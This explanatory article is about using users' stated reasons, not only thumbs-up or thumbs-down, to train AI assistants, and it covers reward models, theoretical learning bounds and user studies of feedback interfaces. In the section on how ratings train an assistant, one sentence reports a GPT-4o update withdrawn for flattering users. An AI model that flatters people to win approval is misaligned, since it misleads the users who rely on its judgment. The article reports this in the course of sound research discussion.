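# Reasons as feedback: training AI assistants on more than thumbs-up and thumbs-down

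## What a rating leaves out and what a reason can add

AI assistants are programs, most of them built on large language models, that answer questions, edit documents and write code. Many let users rate their output with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and developers use those ratings to find faults and train later versions. A *bare rating* is a rating without an explanation, so it records whether the user approved but not why. A *reason* is the user's explanation of why the assistant helped or got in the way, given by picking an item from a menu, marking a passage or writing a sentence. Users can give reasons about any *intervention*, meaning anything an assistant does that they can judge, such as a reply, an edit or an *unprompted suggestion* (help they did not ask for).

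### One thumbs-down, five possible causes

A writer is halfway through a sentence in a grant application when the writing assistant opens a box over the page and proposes a rewrite of the previous sentence. The writer clicks thumbs-down and keeps typing. At least five different complaints could lead to that click, and each calls for a different change.

| The writer's complaint | The change that would help |
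|---|---|
| The rewrite altered the meaning | Better rewrites |
| It arrived mid-sentence | The same rewrite, held back until the writer pauses |
| The box hid the text | The same rewrite at the same moment, in the margin |
| The writer wants no help with wording | No rewrites in this document, or none for this writer |
| The writer had already seen the fault and meant to fix it | A better estimate of what the writer knows |

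Only the complaint about meaning concerns the rewrite itself. In the other four cases the rewrite may have been excellent, and a developer who takes the thumbs-down as a judgment of its quality will train the assistant away from good rewrites without stopping the interruptions. The remedies also conflict. A writer who objected to the timing might welcome the rewrite two minutes later, but a writer who wants no help with wording would object again.

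### How ratings train an assistant

Preference learning means training a system on people's judgements of its outputs instead of on an objective someone has written down. Developers use it when no test can settle which output is right, for instance when judging which of two explanations is clearer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

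People first compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one, sometimes on a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the book that almost everyone then discards the grades and trains only on which response won.

From these records the developer fits a *reward model*, a model that predicts how people would score an output. It assigns each response a number, r, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, turns the difference between two numbers into a probability:

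P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose the model scores rewrite A at 1.5 and rewrite B at 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a person will prefer A. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a difference of 3 would give 0.95. During training, the penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. The developer adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, so a choice that the model gave a low probability changes the scores more than one it gave a high probability.

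In the last step, the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely while keeping the assistant close to its starting point. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry assumption. A single thumbs-down doesn't compare two responses, so developers either pair a badly rated response with a well rated one or use a method that accepts one-bit labels directly. All of these methods optimize hard for a number that stands for approval, which has known risks. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model flatter users.

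Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* that most existing methods predict preference from the text of the response. That text leaves out when a suggestion appeared and what box it came in. If the interrupted writer's thumbs-down is used to train such a reward model, it counts entirely against the wording of the rewrite.

Recording the timing and layout would help, but a thumbs-down still wouldn't show which feature the writer disliked. Suppose a reward model is a weighted sum of three features: the rewrite is shorter than the original, it arrives mid-sentence, and it opens over the page. All three weights start at zero. A suggestion with all three features gets a thumbs-down, which counts as a preference for no suggestion over this one. One step of training then lowers all three weights by the same amount. Short rewrites now score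 worse, although the writer may have liked the brevity. More ratings can separate the causes if the assistant's behaviour varies enough. For example, if the same short rewrite gets a thumbs-up when it arrives at a pause, the weight on brevity rises again. If the writer instead picks "bad moment" from a menu, the model can be trained on the cause without waiting for more ratings.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, describe the general form of this problem. Options usually differ in many ways, and the standard Bradley–Terry model treats every difference as an equally plausible cause of the choice. People find some causes more plausible than others. When told that a student chose Brown University over Penn State, they think of class sizes and the liberal arts, not of Brown coming earlier in the alphabet. To build some of this judgment into a preference model, Wojtowicz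 and colleagues had a language model write out possible reasons for choices and condensed them into about ten named dimensions per subject, such as privacy for moral dilemmas or emotional depth for films. After each choice, participants read what the model would infer from it and could correct those inferences. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, restricting the model to the named dimensions improved its predictions of new choices, and the participants' corrections improved them further.

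A short list of named qualities may cover less of what people like and dislike in an assistant's prose than in films. When the same researchers derived fifteen dimensions for chatbot responses, these captured only 6% of the variation among the options, compared with roughly 14 to 17% for dilemmas, films and wines.

There is also evidence that bare verdicts work well for their purpose. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback*, a survey from August 2026, analyses HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which several annotators compared responses, scored them and explained their judgments in writing. It reports that a single annotator's binary choice already held most of the information needed to predict the majority's choice, and that scores and written comments added only a little. This test favours binary choices, since the majority's choice is itself a tally of them. The comments added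 much more information about how strongly the annotator preferred one response, about 0.9 bits beyond what the choice revealed. The survey concludes that binary labels suffice for a general direction and that language is more useful for targeted improvement, which is what the writer's complaint about timing calls for.

### Feedback channels, from least to most detail

A *feedback channel* is the part of a product that collects users' judgements. The simplest is a one-click rating, which is equally consistent with all five of the writer's complaints.

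A menu of causes lets a user explain a rating with a second click, but only if the menu's designer thought of the cause. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, built their menu from explanations that three annotators wrote in their own words about what they liked and disliked in 100 responses. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 kinds of liking and 19 kinds of disliking. Those annotators were reading finished answers to questions about documents, so a menu for interruptions would need new explanations from people whom an assistant had interrupted.

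Marking a passage shows where the fault is. In the main part of the same study, four new annotators highlighted passages and ticked the causes that applied. They marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages per response and only 0.5 liked ones. A pair of responses took 455 seconds with marks, causes and an overall choice, only 9% longer than the 419 seconds for the choice alone. But these were paid annotators who had to read two long answers closely in either case. The proportional increase in time is surely much larger for a user in the middle of a task, who would otherwise click once or not at all. Marking a passage also doesn't help a writer who objects to when the box appeared.

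Free text can express any of the five complaints, including ones that no designer foresaw, and it can state limits, such as "not while I'm typing". But Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that a developer needs some way to translate what a person says into the number that a reward model learns from. Their example of a simple method is a sentiment classifier, which turns a comment into −1, 0 or +1, but a developer who keeps only that score loses the reason.

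The last channel is the corrected output, in which the user fixes the text directly. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) treats such edits as a natural by-product of writing and coding assistants. Developers can use an edit as a model answer for the assistant to imitate, or as the preferred version in a comparison with the original response. An edit shows what the text should have been in more detail than any comment could, but it doesn't give a reason, and it can't show that the assistant should have offered the rewrite later. If the writer accepts the rewrite and changes "three years" to "two years", nobody can tell from the edit alone whether the assistant misread the application or the writer's plans have changed.

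Much of this detail is lost in training. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, orders training methods by how much they compress people's feedback, from those that show the model the full critique to those that reduce it to a single number. Lambert writes that written critiques and marked passages give a richer signal but are harder to collect and are rarely used extensively in practice.

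### Who starts it, and whether anyone says anything

Users give some feedback because the product asks for it and some because they choose to. When an annotator must answer every question, a missing answer is just a gap in the data. When feedback is voluntary, Metz and colleagues note, silence may mean agreement, and the people who do respond are likely to be very pleased or very annoyed. Chang and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3% of users give voluntary ratings. A thousand interrupted writers might therefore give only twenty ratings, and those twenty people may not resemble the rest.

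Unprompted comments are more plentiful, because people talk to assistants anyway. The user's next message after a response, the *follow-up message*, may contain a complaint, a correction or thanks, or none of these. Even when people volunteer comments, they can add little to a rating. For *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications*, Eiband, Völkel and colleagues (2020) collected 45,448 reviews of Facebook, Netflix, Google Maps and Google Assistant. A first inspection suggested that most of them praised the app or repeated the star rating in words. To find problems, the researchers excluded every review above three stars, which removed over 70% of the material.

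Users also reveal judgements without stating them, as when they dismiss a box, copy an answer, undo an edit or scroll back. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of 59 paid workers as they read chatbot answers and said which they preferred. A reward model that used only the text predicted those preferences 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. Adding the behavioural traces raised its accuracy to 64%. Such traces take no effort from the user, and they exist even for the 97% or more who never click a rating. But they helped predict which answer people preferred, not why. When the writer dismisses the box, that is in effect a thumbs-down, with the same five possible explanations.

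### Repairing, adapting, changing the default

Suppose the writer does explain: "Not while I'm in the middle of a sentence." The assistant can repair the present intervention by closing the box and offering the rewrite again at the next pause. It can also adapt to this user by holding its suggestions for pauses in later sessions. Or the developer can make the later timing the default for everyone, including people who never complained. Each use needs its own test, because an assistant that succeeds at repair may still fail at the other two. Repair can be tested within the conversation, adaptation in a later session with no reminder, and a better default only among other users.

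It is well documented that agents can fix a mistake when corrected and still not apply the correction to later tasks. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took records of programmers correcting coding agents and built 19 new tasks where the old corrections should apply, with 29 points to check. Without access to the corrections, agents complied 32% of the time, averaged over six models. With Mem0, a system that stores past exchanges and retrieves relevant ones, they still violated 57.5% of the preferences. Writing every preference into the agent's instructions raised compliance only to 55%, and some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to follow it. Compliance was highest, at 70%, when the rules stated when they applied and a checker tested them while the agent worked. Zhou and colleagues picked the tasks by hand, partly for repetition, so these rates may apply better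 to corrections that programmers have to repeat than to ordinary ones.

Users notice whether their corrections last. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) studied a companion app over an extended period. Six participants reported that the app took up their feedback, and nine described corrections that did not last or said they had given up correcting it. Where the correction ends up seems to matter a good deal. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) tested personal agents that keep notes between sessions and can carry a user's mistaken claim forward in them. One agent's failure rate on later tasks in the same domain fell from 36.3% to 33.6% when the user took the claim back in conversation, and to 30.3% when the user had the notes themselves edited. Some newer evaluations measure whether a correction has a lasting effect. The benchmark in *Jev-DLC*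 (2026) gives credit for a correction only when it improves decisions after the exchange in which the user made it.

Adaptation can also go too far. Users seldom spell out the *scope* of a reason, which is how widely its lesson should apply. Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024) found in *RLVF* that a model given feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss" in its prompt tends to apply it where it is irrelevant. One precaution is to keep some corrections out of the permanent record, as the memory system in *MindMemOS* (2026) does with those that matter only to the current task. The writer's "not while I'm in the middle of a sentence" is probably worth keeping, while "Leave this paragraph alone" probably matters only to the current task.

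Changing the default serves people other than those who gave the reasons. Cloudscape, a design system for web products, advises designers in *Generative AI feedback* to keep follow-up questions short because the answers benefit product teams and not users directly. A developer who generalizes from a reason also needs to know how many others share it. When CH-Wang and colleagues had all four annotators mark the same 100 items, the annotators agreed moderately on which response was better but hardly at all on the exact passages and causes. The researchers do not read this as outright disagreement, because annotators did not have to list every fault and might well endorse one another's complaints. The developer would have to ask other writers whether they mind being interrupted mid-sentence, or test the later timing on them.

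## How much reasons can speed up learning in theory

Suppose the developer of the writing assistant considers all five explanations for the writer's thumbs-down equally likely. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about which of the five explanations is correct is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The writer would have clicked thumbs-down in all five cases, so the click leaves them equally likely and removes none of this uncertainty.

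Now let the writer pick a cause from a menu that lists all five. Assume that the choice is right 80% of the time and that the errors spread evenly, which leaves each of the other four causes a probability of 5%. The remaining uncertainty is

−0.8 × log₂ 0.8 − 4 × 0.05 × log₂ 0.05 = 1.12 bits

so the menu choice removes 1.20 bits, about half. If the writer has the same complaint another day and picks the same cause again, its probability rises to 98.5% and only 0.15 bits remain. That holds only if the errors are independent. A writer who always picks "bad moment" because it seems more polite than "bad rewrite" would make the same error twice, and the second answer would add nothing.

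To find the cause from ratings alone, the developer would need at least three, each on a well-chosen variation of the suggestion, because two ratings have only four possible outcomes.

Training on ratings can yield even less than this count suggests. Many methods have a model attempt the same task several times and reinforce the attempts that score above the group's average. If every attempt gets the same score, none is above average and the model learns nothing. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance of this as pᴺ + (1 − p)ᴺ for N attempts that each succeed with probability p. With eight attempts at a task that the model solves 1% of the time, the chance is 92%. Written criticism can differ from one failed attempt to the next, so a model that learns to predict the criticism can learn from every failure.

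### Learning when the reward is hidden

The menu calculation covers a single complaint with a known list of causes. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) model a whole series of exchanges. In each round the assistant takes an action, such as offering a rewrite in the margin. A reward between 0 and 1 represents how well the action served the user, but the assistant sees only a comment, never the reward. Its *regret* is the total reward it missed by not taking the best action in every round.

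The assistant is trying to find the right *hypothesis*, written η. A hypothesis describes the user completely enough to determine the reward of every action and the comments the user would make. For the writer, it might be "wants rewrites, but only at pauses". The assistant must be able to work out the reward of each action from any hypothesis, but it doesn't need to predict the comments.

To learn from a comment, the assistant uses a *verifier*, a function ℓ(a, o, η) that compares the comment o on action a with a hypothesis η. It returns 0 if they are consistent and a penalty of up to 1 if they are not. The verifier can rule hypotheses out but cannot confirm that one is true. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads with probability 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The assistant guesses heads and learns that the guess matched. This rules out 0, since such a coin never lands heads, but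 leaves 0.1 and 0.5. A comment that the coin seems to favour tails would count against 0.5 as well.

This elimination is faster when comments on past actions reveal more about the rewards of new ones. Xu and colleagues measure this with the *transfer eluder dimension*, which extends an older measure for learning from rewards. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for each new action, two hypotheses fit all the earlier comments but predict clearly different rewards. After a bare thumbs-down, the hypotheses "only at pauses" and "no help with wording" both fit, but they predict opposite results for a rewrite offered at a pause. If the writer had said "not while I'm typing", the verifier could already have told them apart.

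In symbols, an action a depends on earlier actions a₁, …, aₙ at tolerance ε if every pair of hypotheses η and η′ that satisfies

Σᵢ ( E[ℓ(aᵢ, O, η)] − ℓ_min(aᵢ) ) ≤ ε²

also satisfies

|r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε

Here O is a random comment from a user whom η′ describes, and E is the average over such comments. The term ℓ_min(aᵢ) is the lowest average penalty that any hypothesis gets on those comments, and r_η(a) is the reward of a under η. The top line holds when η explains that user's comments almost as well as possible, and the bottom line holds when the two hypotheses also agree about the new action. The transfer eluder dimension, dim_TE, is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on the ones before it, at some tolerance of ε or more.

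### Finding a hidden sequence of steps

The gain from richer comments can be very large. Xu and colleagues consider a problem whose solution is a hidden sequence of L reasoning steps, each chosen from a set S of possible steps. An answer earns a reward of 1 if every step is right and 0 otherwise. The last column of the table shows the case of 5 steps with 10 options each, which is like opening a combination lock with five dials.

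| What the feedback contains | Order of the dimension | With \|S\| = 10 and L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole answer is right | \|S\|^L | 100,000 |
| Where the first error is | \|S\| × L | 50 |
| The first error and its correction | L | 5 |
| The full correct answer | 1 | 1 |

With the reward alone, a failed attempt rules out only that combination. If the user points to the first wrong dial, the assistant can try its ten digits one at a time and move on when the user points to a later dial. If the user also gives the correction, each attempt fixes at least one dial. These figures are orders of growth without constant factors, so they don't give the number of ratings or comments a developer would need.

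The example favours comments in two ways. First, its reward gives no credit for a nearly correct answer. If users rated answers by the share of correct steps, the assistant could change one step at a time and see how the score changes. This would take on the order of |S| × L attempts, about as many as when users point out the first error. Second, the table leaves out the user's effort, even though a user who supplies the full correct answer has done the whole task.

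A second example from Xu and colleagues is closer to marking passages. The assistant must guess a string of L zeros and ones, and the feedback marks each position as right or wrong. The dimension is 1 for any length, since the assistant can flip every wrong position after one attempt. With only an overall verdict, the assistant must search among 2^L candidates, more than a million for 20 positions.

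Xu and colleagues also prove that, by this measure, learning from comments is no harder than learning from rewards if the comments separate the hypotheses at least as well as the rewards would. A comment that includes a rating meets this condition, because the assistant could ignore everything else in it. The comment "I was in the middle of a sentence" may not meet it, because the writer might have welcomed the rewrite anyway. If the comments are random text, the dimension is infinite.

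### HELiX and its guarantee

To show that an algorithm can exploit informative comments, Xu and colleagues designed HELiX (Hypothesis Elimination using Language-informed Exploration). In each round, it drops the hypotheses whose average penalty exceeds the lowest average by more than a set amount. If one action is best under all the remaining hypotheses, HELiX takes it. Suppose "only at pauses" and "only in the margin" both remain for the writer. A rewrite in the margin at a pause suits both, so HELiX would offer that without finding out which is true. If no action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes the one with the highest reward under any of them. Either the action turns out well or the comment on it helps to rule out the overoptimistic hypothesis.

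Apart from constants and some logarithmic factors, the regret of HELiX after T rounds is at most

T^(3/4) × (log N)^(1/4) × √dim_TE

where N is the number of hypotheses, counting nearly identical ones once. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but slowly. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many rounds. If the verifier's penalty is the squared error of a score that the assistant can read off the comments, the total grows with √T instead, and four times as many rounds are enough.

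How much richer comments could help depends on the other two factors, the dimension and the number of hypotheses. The bound grows with the square root of the dimension, so cutting the dimension from 100,000 to 50 shrinks the bound about 45-fold if nothing else changes. The number of hypotheses matters much less. Raising it from a thousand to a million increases the bound by only 19% if the dimension stays the same, so in theory an assistant can consider many possible complaints with little loss.

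A developer can't use the formula to forecast how many comments a writing assistant needs because, as Xu and colleagues note, nobody can estimate the dimension directly when a language model interprets the comments. Learning can also be easy when the dimension is high. If every comment names the best action but gives no information about how good the others are, the dimension can be infinite, yet HELiX needs only one comment.

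The experiments used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, to approximate the parts of HELiX that can't be computed exactly. Each turn, the model wrote three hypotheses with a preferred action for each, then scored every action under every hypothesis. It played Battleship, in which the player fires at a grid to sink hidden ships, and Minesweeper, in which the player uncovers squares while avoiding mines, for at most 20 turns per game. The model saw hits, misses and the current board but not its score. In both games, HELiX collected more reward than the same model writing one hypothesis and acting on it. HELiX also beat a version of itself that never checked for an action on which all hypotheses agreed. It used about four times as much text as the single-hypothesis player.

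All the players received the same feedback, so these tests compare ways of using rich feedback but don't measure how much better it is than a bare rating. The feedback also came from the rules of the games, so it was always accurate about misses, while people who explain a complaint are less reliable.

### Three assumptions about the user

The guarantee for HELiX holds only if the true hypothesis is among those the assistant considers. If an assistant never considered that the writer might already have seen a fault, it could wrongly conclude that it had reported the fault at a bad time. It would then wait for pauses to report faults the writer already knew about. Xu and colleagues analyse what happens when other conditions hold only approximately, but they still assume the true hypothesis is in the set. When they checked ten Battleship games by hand, the true hypothesis was among the model's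 three proposals at about 96% of the steps. A Battleship board has a fixed number of cells and ships, whereas people's tastes in prose are hard to list, as Wojtowicz and colleagues found with chatbot responses.

Even with the right hypothesis, the assistant may misjudge what it implies, such as whether ten seconds of silence counts as a pause under "only at pauses." If the predicted rewards are off by at most δ, the bound grows by up to 2δ per round. With δ = 0.05, that could add as much as 100 points over 1,000 rounds, and more comments wouldn't reduce the average below 0.1 per round.

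The assistant must also interpret the comments correctly. "Not now" could mean "wait for a pause" or "not in this document", and a verifier that always chose one reading would rule out the true hypothesis for some users. Occasional mistakes do no lasting harm if they cancel out on average. If a persistent error raises the true hypothesis's average penalty by at most Δ, Xu and colleagues derive an extra term in the bound that grows with every round and is proportional to √Δ, so reducing Δ a hundredfold reduces this term only tenfold.

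Finally, the feedback must be unbiased, meaning the true hypothesis fits the user's comments at least as well, on average, as any other. A writer who sometimes clicks the wrong menu item can still meet this condition. But people do misreport their reasons, and the polite writer who blames every bad rewrite on its timing gives biased feedback. Each complaint would make the assistant more confident in the wrong explanation. The extra term in √Δ also covers this case, because the mathematics is the same whether the user misstates the reason or the assistant misreads it. But Δ is small only if the wrong explanation fits the comments barely better than the right one.

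Xu and colleagues also extend the model so that the best action can change with the situation, for instance between drafting and revising, but the user's underlying wishes must still stay the same.

### Naming the feature that makes the difference

Older theoretical work studies simpler reasons that each name a single feature. In *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) imagine a voice assistant that asks whether its owner liked a film, and the owner says yes and adds, "I really like John Hurt." The remark takes almost no effort and can be far more useful for the next recommendation than the yes.

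Dasgupta and colleagues study a version in which the program also has to justify its answer. Suppose a program that sorts animals labels a seahorse a mammal and cites a horse as a similar case. The teacher replies that it is a fish and names a feature that separates the two animals, "lives in water". The feature only has to separate the seahorse's group from the horse's, not all fish from all mammals, since whales live in water too. Similarly, a writing assistant could justify a suggestion by citing an earlier one that the writer accepted, and the writer could answer, "That one didn't come mid-sentence."

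The theory assumes that the cases fall into m groups, that all cases in a group have the same label, and that each pair of groups with different labels has a feature that separates them. The program keeps a list of rules, each based on an example. When a rule wrongly covers a new case, the program adds a condition that excludes every case with the feature the teacher named. If no rule applies and the program's default answer is wrong, it starts a new rule from the teacher's feature. Each mistake adds one condition, and there are at most m rules with at most m conditions each, so the program makes at most m² mistakes.

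This bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, which can even be infinite. If a writer's situations fell into six groups, the assistant would make at most 36 mistakes, whether it recorded ten facts about each suggestion or ten thousand. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, later proved that any algorithm must make on the order of m² mistakes in the worst case. In practice the number may be much lower. In a demonstration with 101 animals and 21 features, the program made 14 mistakes before it had learned the classification, even though the simulated teacher chose at random among the suitable features.

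Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, constructed an extreme case. Every example has infinitely many yes-or-no features, and one of them, unknown to the program, is the correct label. If the program learns only whether it was right, an adversary who chooses the examples can make it fail in every round, because infinitely many features always remain possible. If the teacher also gives reasons, the program can answer "no" and cite an example that lacks every feature. When that answer is first wrong, the only feature the teacher can name is the one that determines the label, so the program makes at most one mistake.

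### The cost of a wrong reason

All of these bounds assume a teacher who is always right. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) analyses an algorithm that makes at most m(m − 1) + mk mistakes when there are m groups and up to k answers are wrong or don't fit them. For a writer with six groups of situations and five misleading answers, the limit is 60 mistakes, half of them due to the misleading answers. If each group had its own label, Sabato's bound would allow only about six extra mistakes per wrong answer, however many groups there were. That bound doesn't apply to the writing assistant, which has only two labels, welcome and unwelcome, for all six groups.

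In general, wrong answers can cause more mistakes. Let d be the largest number of mistakes that the best algorithm makes with a perfect teacher. Bar Oz and colleagues show that k wrong answers raise this to at most (k + 1)d + k, and that for some problems no algorithm can do much better. With d = 10 and k = 20, the limit is 230 mistakes, and for some problems every algorithm can be forced to make at least 188. When a program learns from labels alone and many labels are wrong, each wrong label adds little more than one mistake. Reasons can make d much smaller, but a wrong reason can cause as many as d further mistakes. In the worst cases, if the teacher keeps giving wrong answers at a low, steady rate, the program keeps making extra mistakes at a steady rate, however much experience it has.

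To prove this, Bar Oz and colleagues borrowed a method from cryptography for splitting a secret. Any d pieces of feedback about the same cited example reveal the rule, but d − 1 reveal nothing. People's reasons are rarely like that. For example, "not while I'm typing" is informative by itself. The researchers also show that some problems tolerate errors much better, but it is an open question which properties make the difference.

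Wrong reasons do less harm when a comment only nudges a choice. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) studies a system that helps people find a language model they like, in which comments shift the candidates' scores. In the paper's analysis, a unit of informative language lowers the bound on regret by one unit, and a unit of misleading language raises it by at most one.

The program can also limit the damage by waiting for more evidence before it adopts a rule. In Dasgupta and Sabato's method, it counts how often the teacher names a feature and changes a rule only when the count exceeds the number of wrong answers that could plausibly name the same feature. Sabato's algorithm instead accepts each feature at once but deletes any rule that accumulates too many conditions, because only wrong answers can make a rule that long.

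*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (Li, Jiang and Li, 2026) treats a stated reason as a proposal to test. If a writer said "not while I'm typing", its algorithm, TRACE, would hold each of the next few suggestions until the writer paused. It would adopt this rule only if none of the writer's comments contradicted it. "I wanted that sooner" would count against the rule, while "Keep it shorter" would only suggest another rule to try.

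Li and colleagues calculate how much the named reasons reduce the number of tests the algorithm needs. Without reasons, it must try candidate rules at random, and the number of tests grows with the number of candidates, H. With reasons, the number grows with K/p, where K is the number of rules the user really has and p is the chance that an informative comment reveals a missing one. For 1,000 candidates, three real rules and p = 0.5, that means on the order of 1,000 tests without reasons and 6 with them. The proof allows for reasons that the algorithm fails to spot but not for ones it misreads. In experiments with deliberately corrupted reasons, TRACE held up better than a method that adopted every reason immediately, as long as TRACE could still recognize contradictions. On a film recommendation task with at most 20 attempts, TRACE succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 42% for the best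 method that simply gave a language model the same comments.

Such testing depends on users continuing to comment. If users contradict a wrong rule 30% of the time, it has less than a 3% chance of surviving ten tests. If they object only 2% of the time, which is plausible given how few people volunteer ratings, it has an 82% chance of surviving, and the assistant then adopts it because nobody complained.

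## User studies of how to ask for reasons

Users can correct an assistant's mistaken rules only if they comment, but many never do, or write only "try again". In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people to find out what stops them from giving better feedback. Eleven came from technology companies and universities and regularly used assistants for tasks such as coding, research and creative writing. The other five, who included schoolteachers and retired people, mostly used them for simpler things such as factual questions and advice on clothes.

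Sharma and colleagues analysed the interviews using the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, according to which cooperative speakers stay on topic, say only what they have evidence for, express themselves clearly and give the right amount of information. They found that both assistants and users broke the maxims, and that lapses on one side provoked lapses on the other. They derived four barriers to good feedback from this pattern.

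The barrier of common ground occurs when the assistant loses track of the task. Ten of the 16 participants complained of this, and several responded by starting a new chat, which discards every correction they had made. The barrier of verifiability occurs when the assistant invents facts or sources. Checking whether it has carried out a correction then takes so much work that users stop checking. The barrier of communication occurs when the assistant apologises and repeats its answer instead of asking what the user meant, while the user struggles to put the complaint into words. The barrier of informativeness occurs when the assistant changes more than the user wanted or leaves something out, and the user's reply contains too little detail for it to do better.

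Some complaints are harder to make than others. A writer who is interrupted can easily type "not now", but one who dislikes the rhythm of a rewrite may be unable to say what is wrong with it. Four of the five less experienced users faced a more basic obstacle because they hadn't known they could give feedback at all.

### FeedbackGPT

To lower these barriers, Sharma and colleagues built FeedbackGPT, a chat interface that looks like ChatGPT but has seven extra aids. It ran on an unmodified GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024.

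Two of the aids address common ground. Users can highlight a passage in green or red and attach a comment. The program copies both into their next message, so they don't have to describe where the fault is. They can also undo and redo steps, which lets them try a different correction without abandoning the conversation.

Three more aids help users say what they want. The "feedback huddle" is a separate panel where the model asks short questions until a vague reaction, such as "this doesn't sound right", becomes an instruction. Quick actions are editable templates for common requests, such as regenerating the text with only the highlighted changes. Feedback evaluation checks a message before the user sends it and suggests how to make it clearer or more specific.

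The last two aids help users check results. With one click, users can have the model explain how it interpreted their feedback and which instructions it prioritized. They can also view two versions of a response side by side.

Twenty people who already knew assistants such as ChatGPT then wrote one text with ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, in random order, spending at least 20 minutes on each. They chose from a fellowship application, a plan for improving a neighbourhood and a pitch for a leadership programme. All three drew on personal experience that the model couldn't know, so participants had to correct it. The researchers coded every message that judged or steered a response. A message was goal-referenced if it referred to the aim of the task, actionable if it specified what to change, and articulate if it was easy to interpret.

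| Measure, averaged over participants | ChatGPT | FeedbackGPT | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-referenced messages | 32% | 58% | Yes |
| Actionable messages | 66% | 91% | Yes |
| Articulate messages | 78% | 85% | No |
| Characters per message | 242 | 585 | Yes |
| Own productivity, rated 1 to 5 | 3.63 | 3.65 | No |
| Quality of the text, rated 1 to 5 | 3.87 | 3.91 | No |

The gain in actionable feedback is the most convincing because it has an obvious explanation, which is that highlighting a sentence already shows where the change should go. The increase in length is harder to interpret because FeedbackGPT copies highlighted passages into the message. If the researchers counted the copied text, the assistant wrote some of the 585 characters.

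Participants believed FeedbackGPT helped them express themselves, but the coders found no significant improvement in clarity. Sharma and colleagues give "Need one more version" and "trim to 950 words" as examples of messages that were still vague, although the second seems clear enough. The aids also took effort to use. Nine of the 20 participants still felt the burden of finding the right feedback, and one reported both more control and a higher mental load.

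Since participants had all seven aids at once, the comparison can't show which ones helped. In interviews, people mainly credited the inline comments and the huddle. The first author did most of the coding, and the copied passages may have revealed which system a message came from, although a second coder who coded a fifth of the messages agreed closely. Only the participants rated the finished texts, and nobody trained a model on the feedback. Sharma and colleagues suggest using the versions before and after a correction as training comparisons, but it isn't known whether the richer feedback would produce a better assistant.

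These participants also had a motive that many users lack. They needed to finish the text they were correcting, and good feedback improved the next response. A writer who has just dismissed an unwanted rewrite gets no immediate benefit from explaining why, and a huddle would interrupt them again.

### Buttons, menus and text boxes

Most products have a much smaller form for such moments. Frik, Bernd and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, inspected 40 AI products and features as of about March 2025, including ChatGPT, Claude and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Eight had no feedback mechanism. Then 24 eBay employees from fields such as design, engineering and law each assessed the feedback forms of three products against 11 criteria. The researchers used the results to design a prototype, which 13 eBay buyers and sellers tried in hour-long video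 calls. Each participant imagined a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate answer, and showed how they would report it to eBay. eBay funded the research, employs two of the four authors and plans to use a version of the prototype.

Thumbs worked well as an entry point for ordinary complaints. Participants who had to report an unhelpful or irrelevant answer went straight to them. Those reporting a harmful answer or a technical fault often looked elsewhere first, especially if they thought the thumbs were only for voting. The alternatives did worse. Participants found a five-star scale too finely graded and could overlook a plain text link, and some were unsure how a flag beside the thumbs differed from a thumbs-down.

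Placement affected whether people saw the thumbs and what they thought they were rating. Everyone noticed thumbs below the output, but some missed thumbs laid over an image. Thumbs are also harder to find when users must hover over the output or open a menu. Even when the thumbs were in plain view, participants disagreed about whether they were rating the latest output or the whole feature. Frik and colleagues therefore recommend a bold label above the thumbs that names what the user is rating.

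After a thumbs-down, the prototype displayed eight possible causes and a text box. Most participants liked the menu and found eight a reasonable number, though several wanted "Other" at the end. They preferred short labels to full sentences. Many didn't realise that they could pick more than one cause, and some were still unsure after the researchers replaced the buttons with checkboxes. "Not what I was looking for" added little, because participants thought a thumbs-down already meant that. They were more interested in specific faults, such as "Left out important info".

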